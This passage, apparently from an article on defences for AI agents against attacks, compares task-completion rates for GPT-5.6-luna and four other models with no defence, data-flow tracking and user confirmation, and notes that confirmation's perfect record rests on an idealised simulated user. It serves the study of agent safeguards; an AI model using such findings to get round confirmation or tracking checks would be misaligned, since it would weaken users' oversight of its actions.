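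Defences also affect whether agents finish their work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defence, 18 of 27 (67%) with data-flow tracking, and 7 of 27 (26%) when a simulated user had to confirm actions. Wang and colleagues think the model probably waited at the confirmation, or that the user declined a step the task needed. The other four models completed 63% to 81% of tasks with confirmation and 51% to 66% without any defence. Confirmation therefore doesn't always reduce completion, but the tasks in the two groups differ, so confirmation may not be the reason for the higher rates.

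Confirmation's perfect record depends on the simulated user, who approved only actions requested in the task and never got tired or distracted. A real user may approve the wrong action, as Grigorev did.
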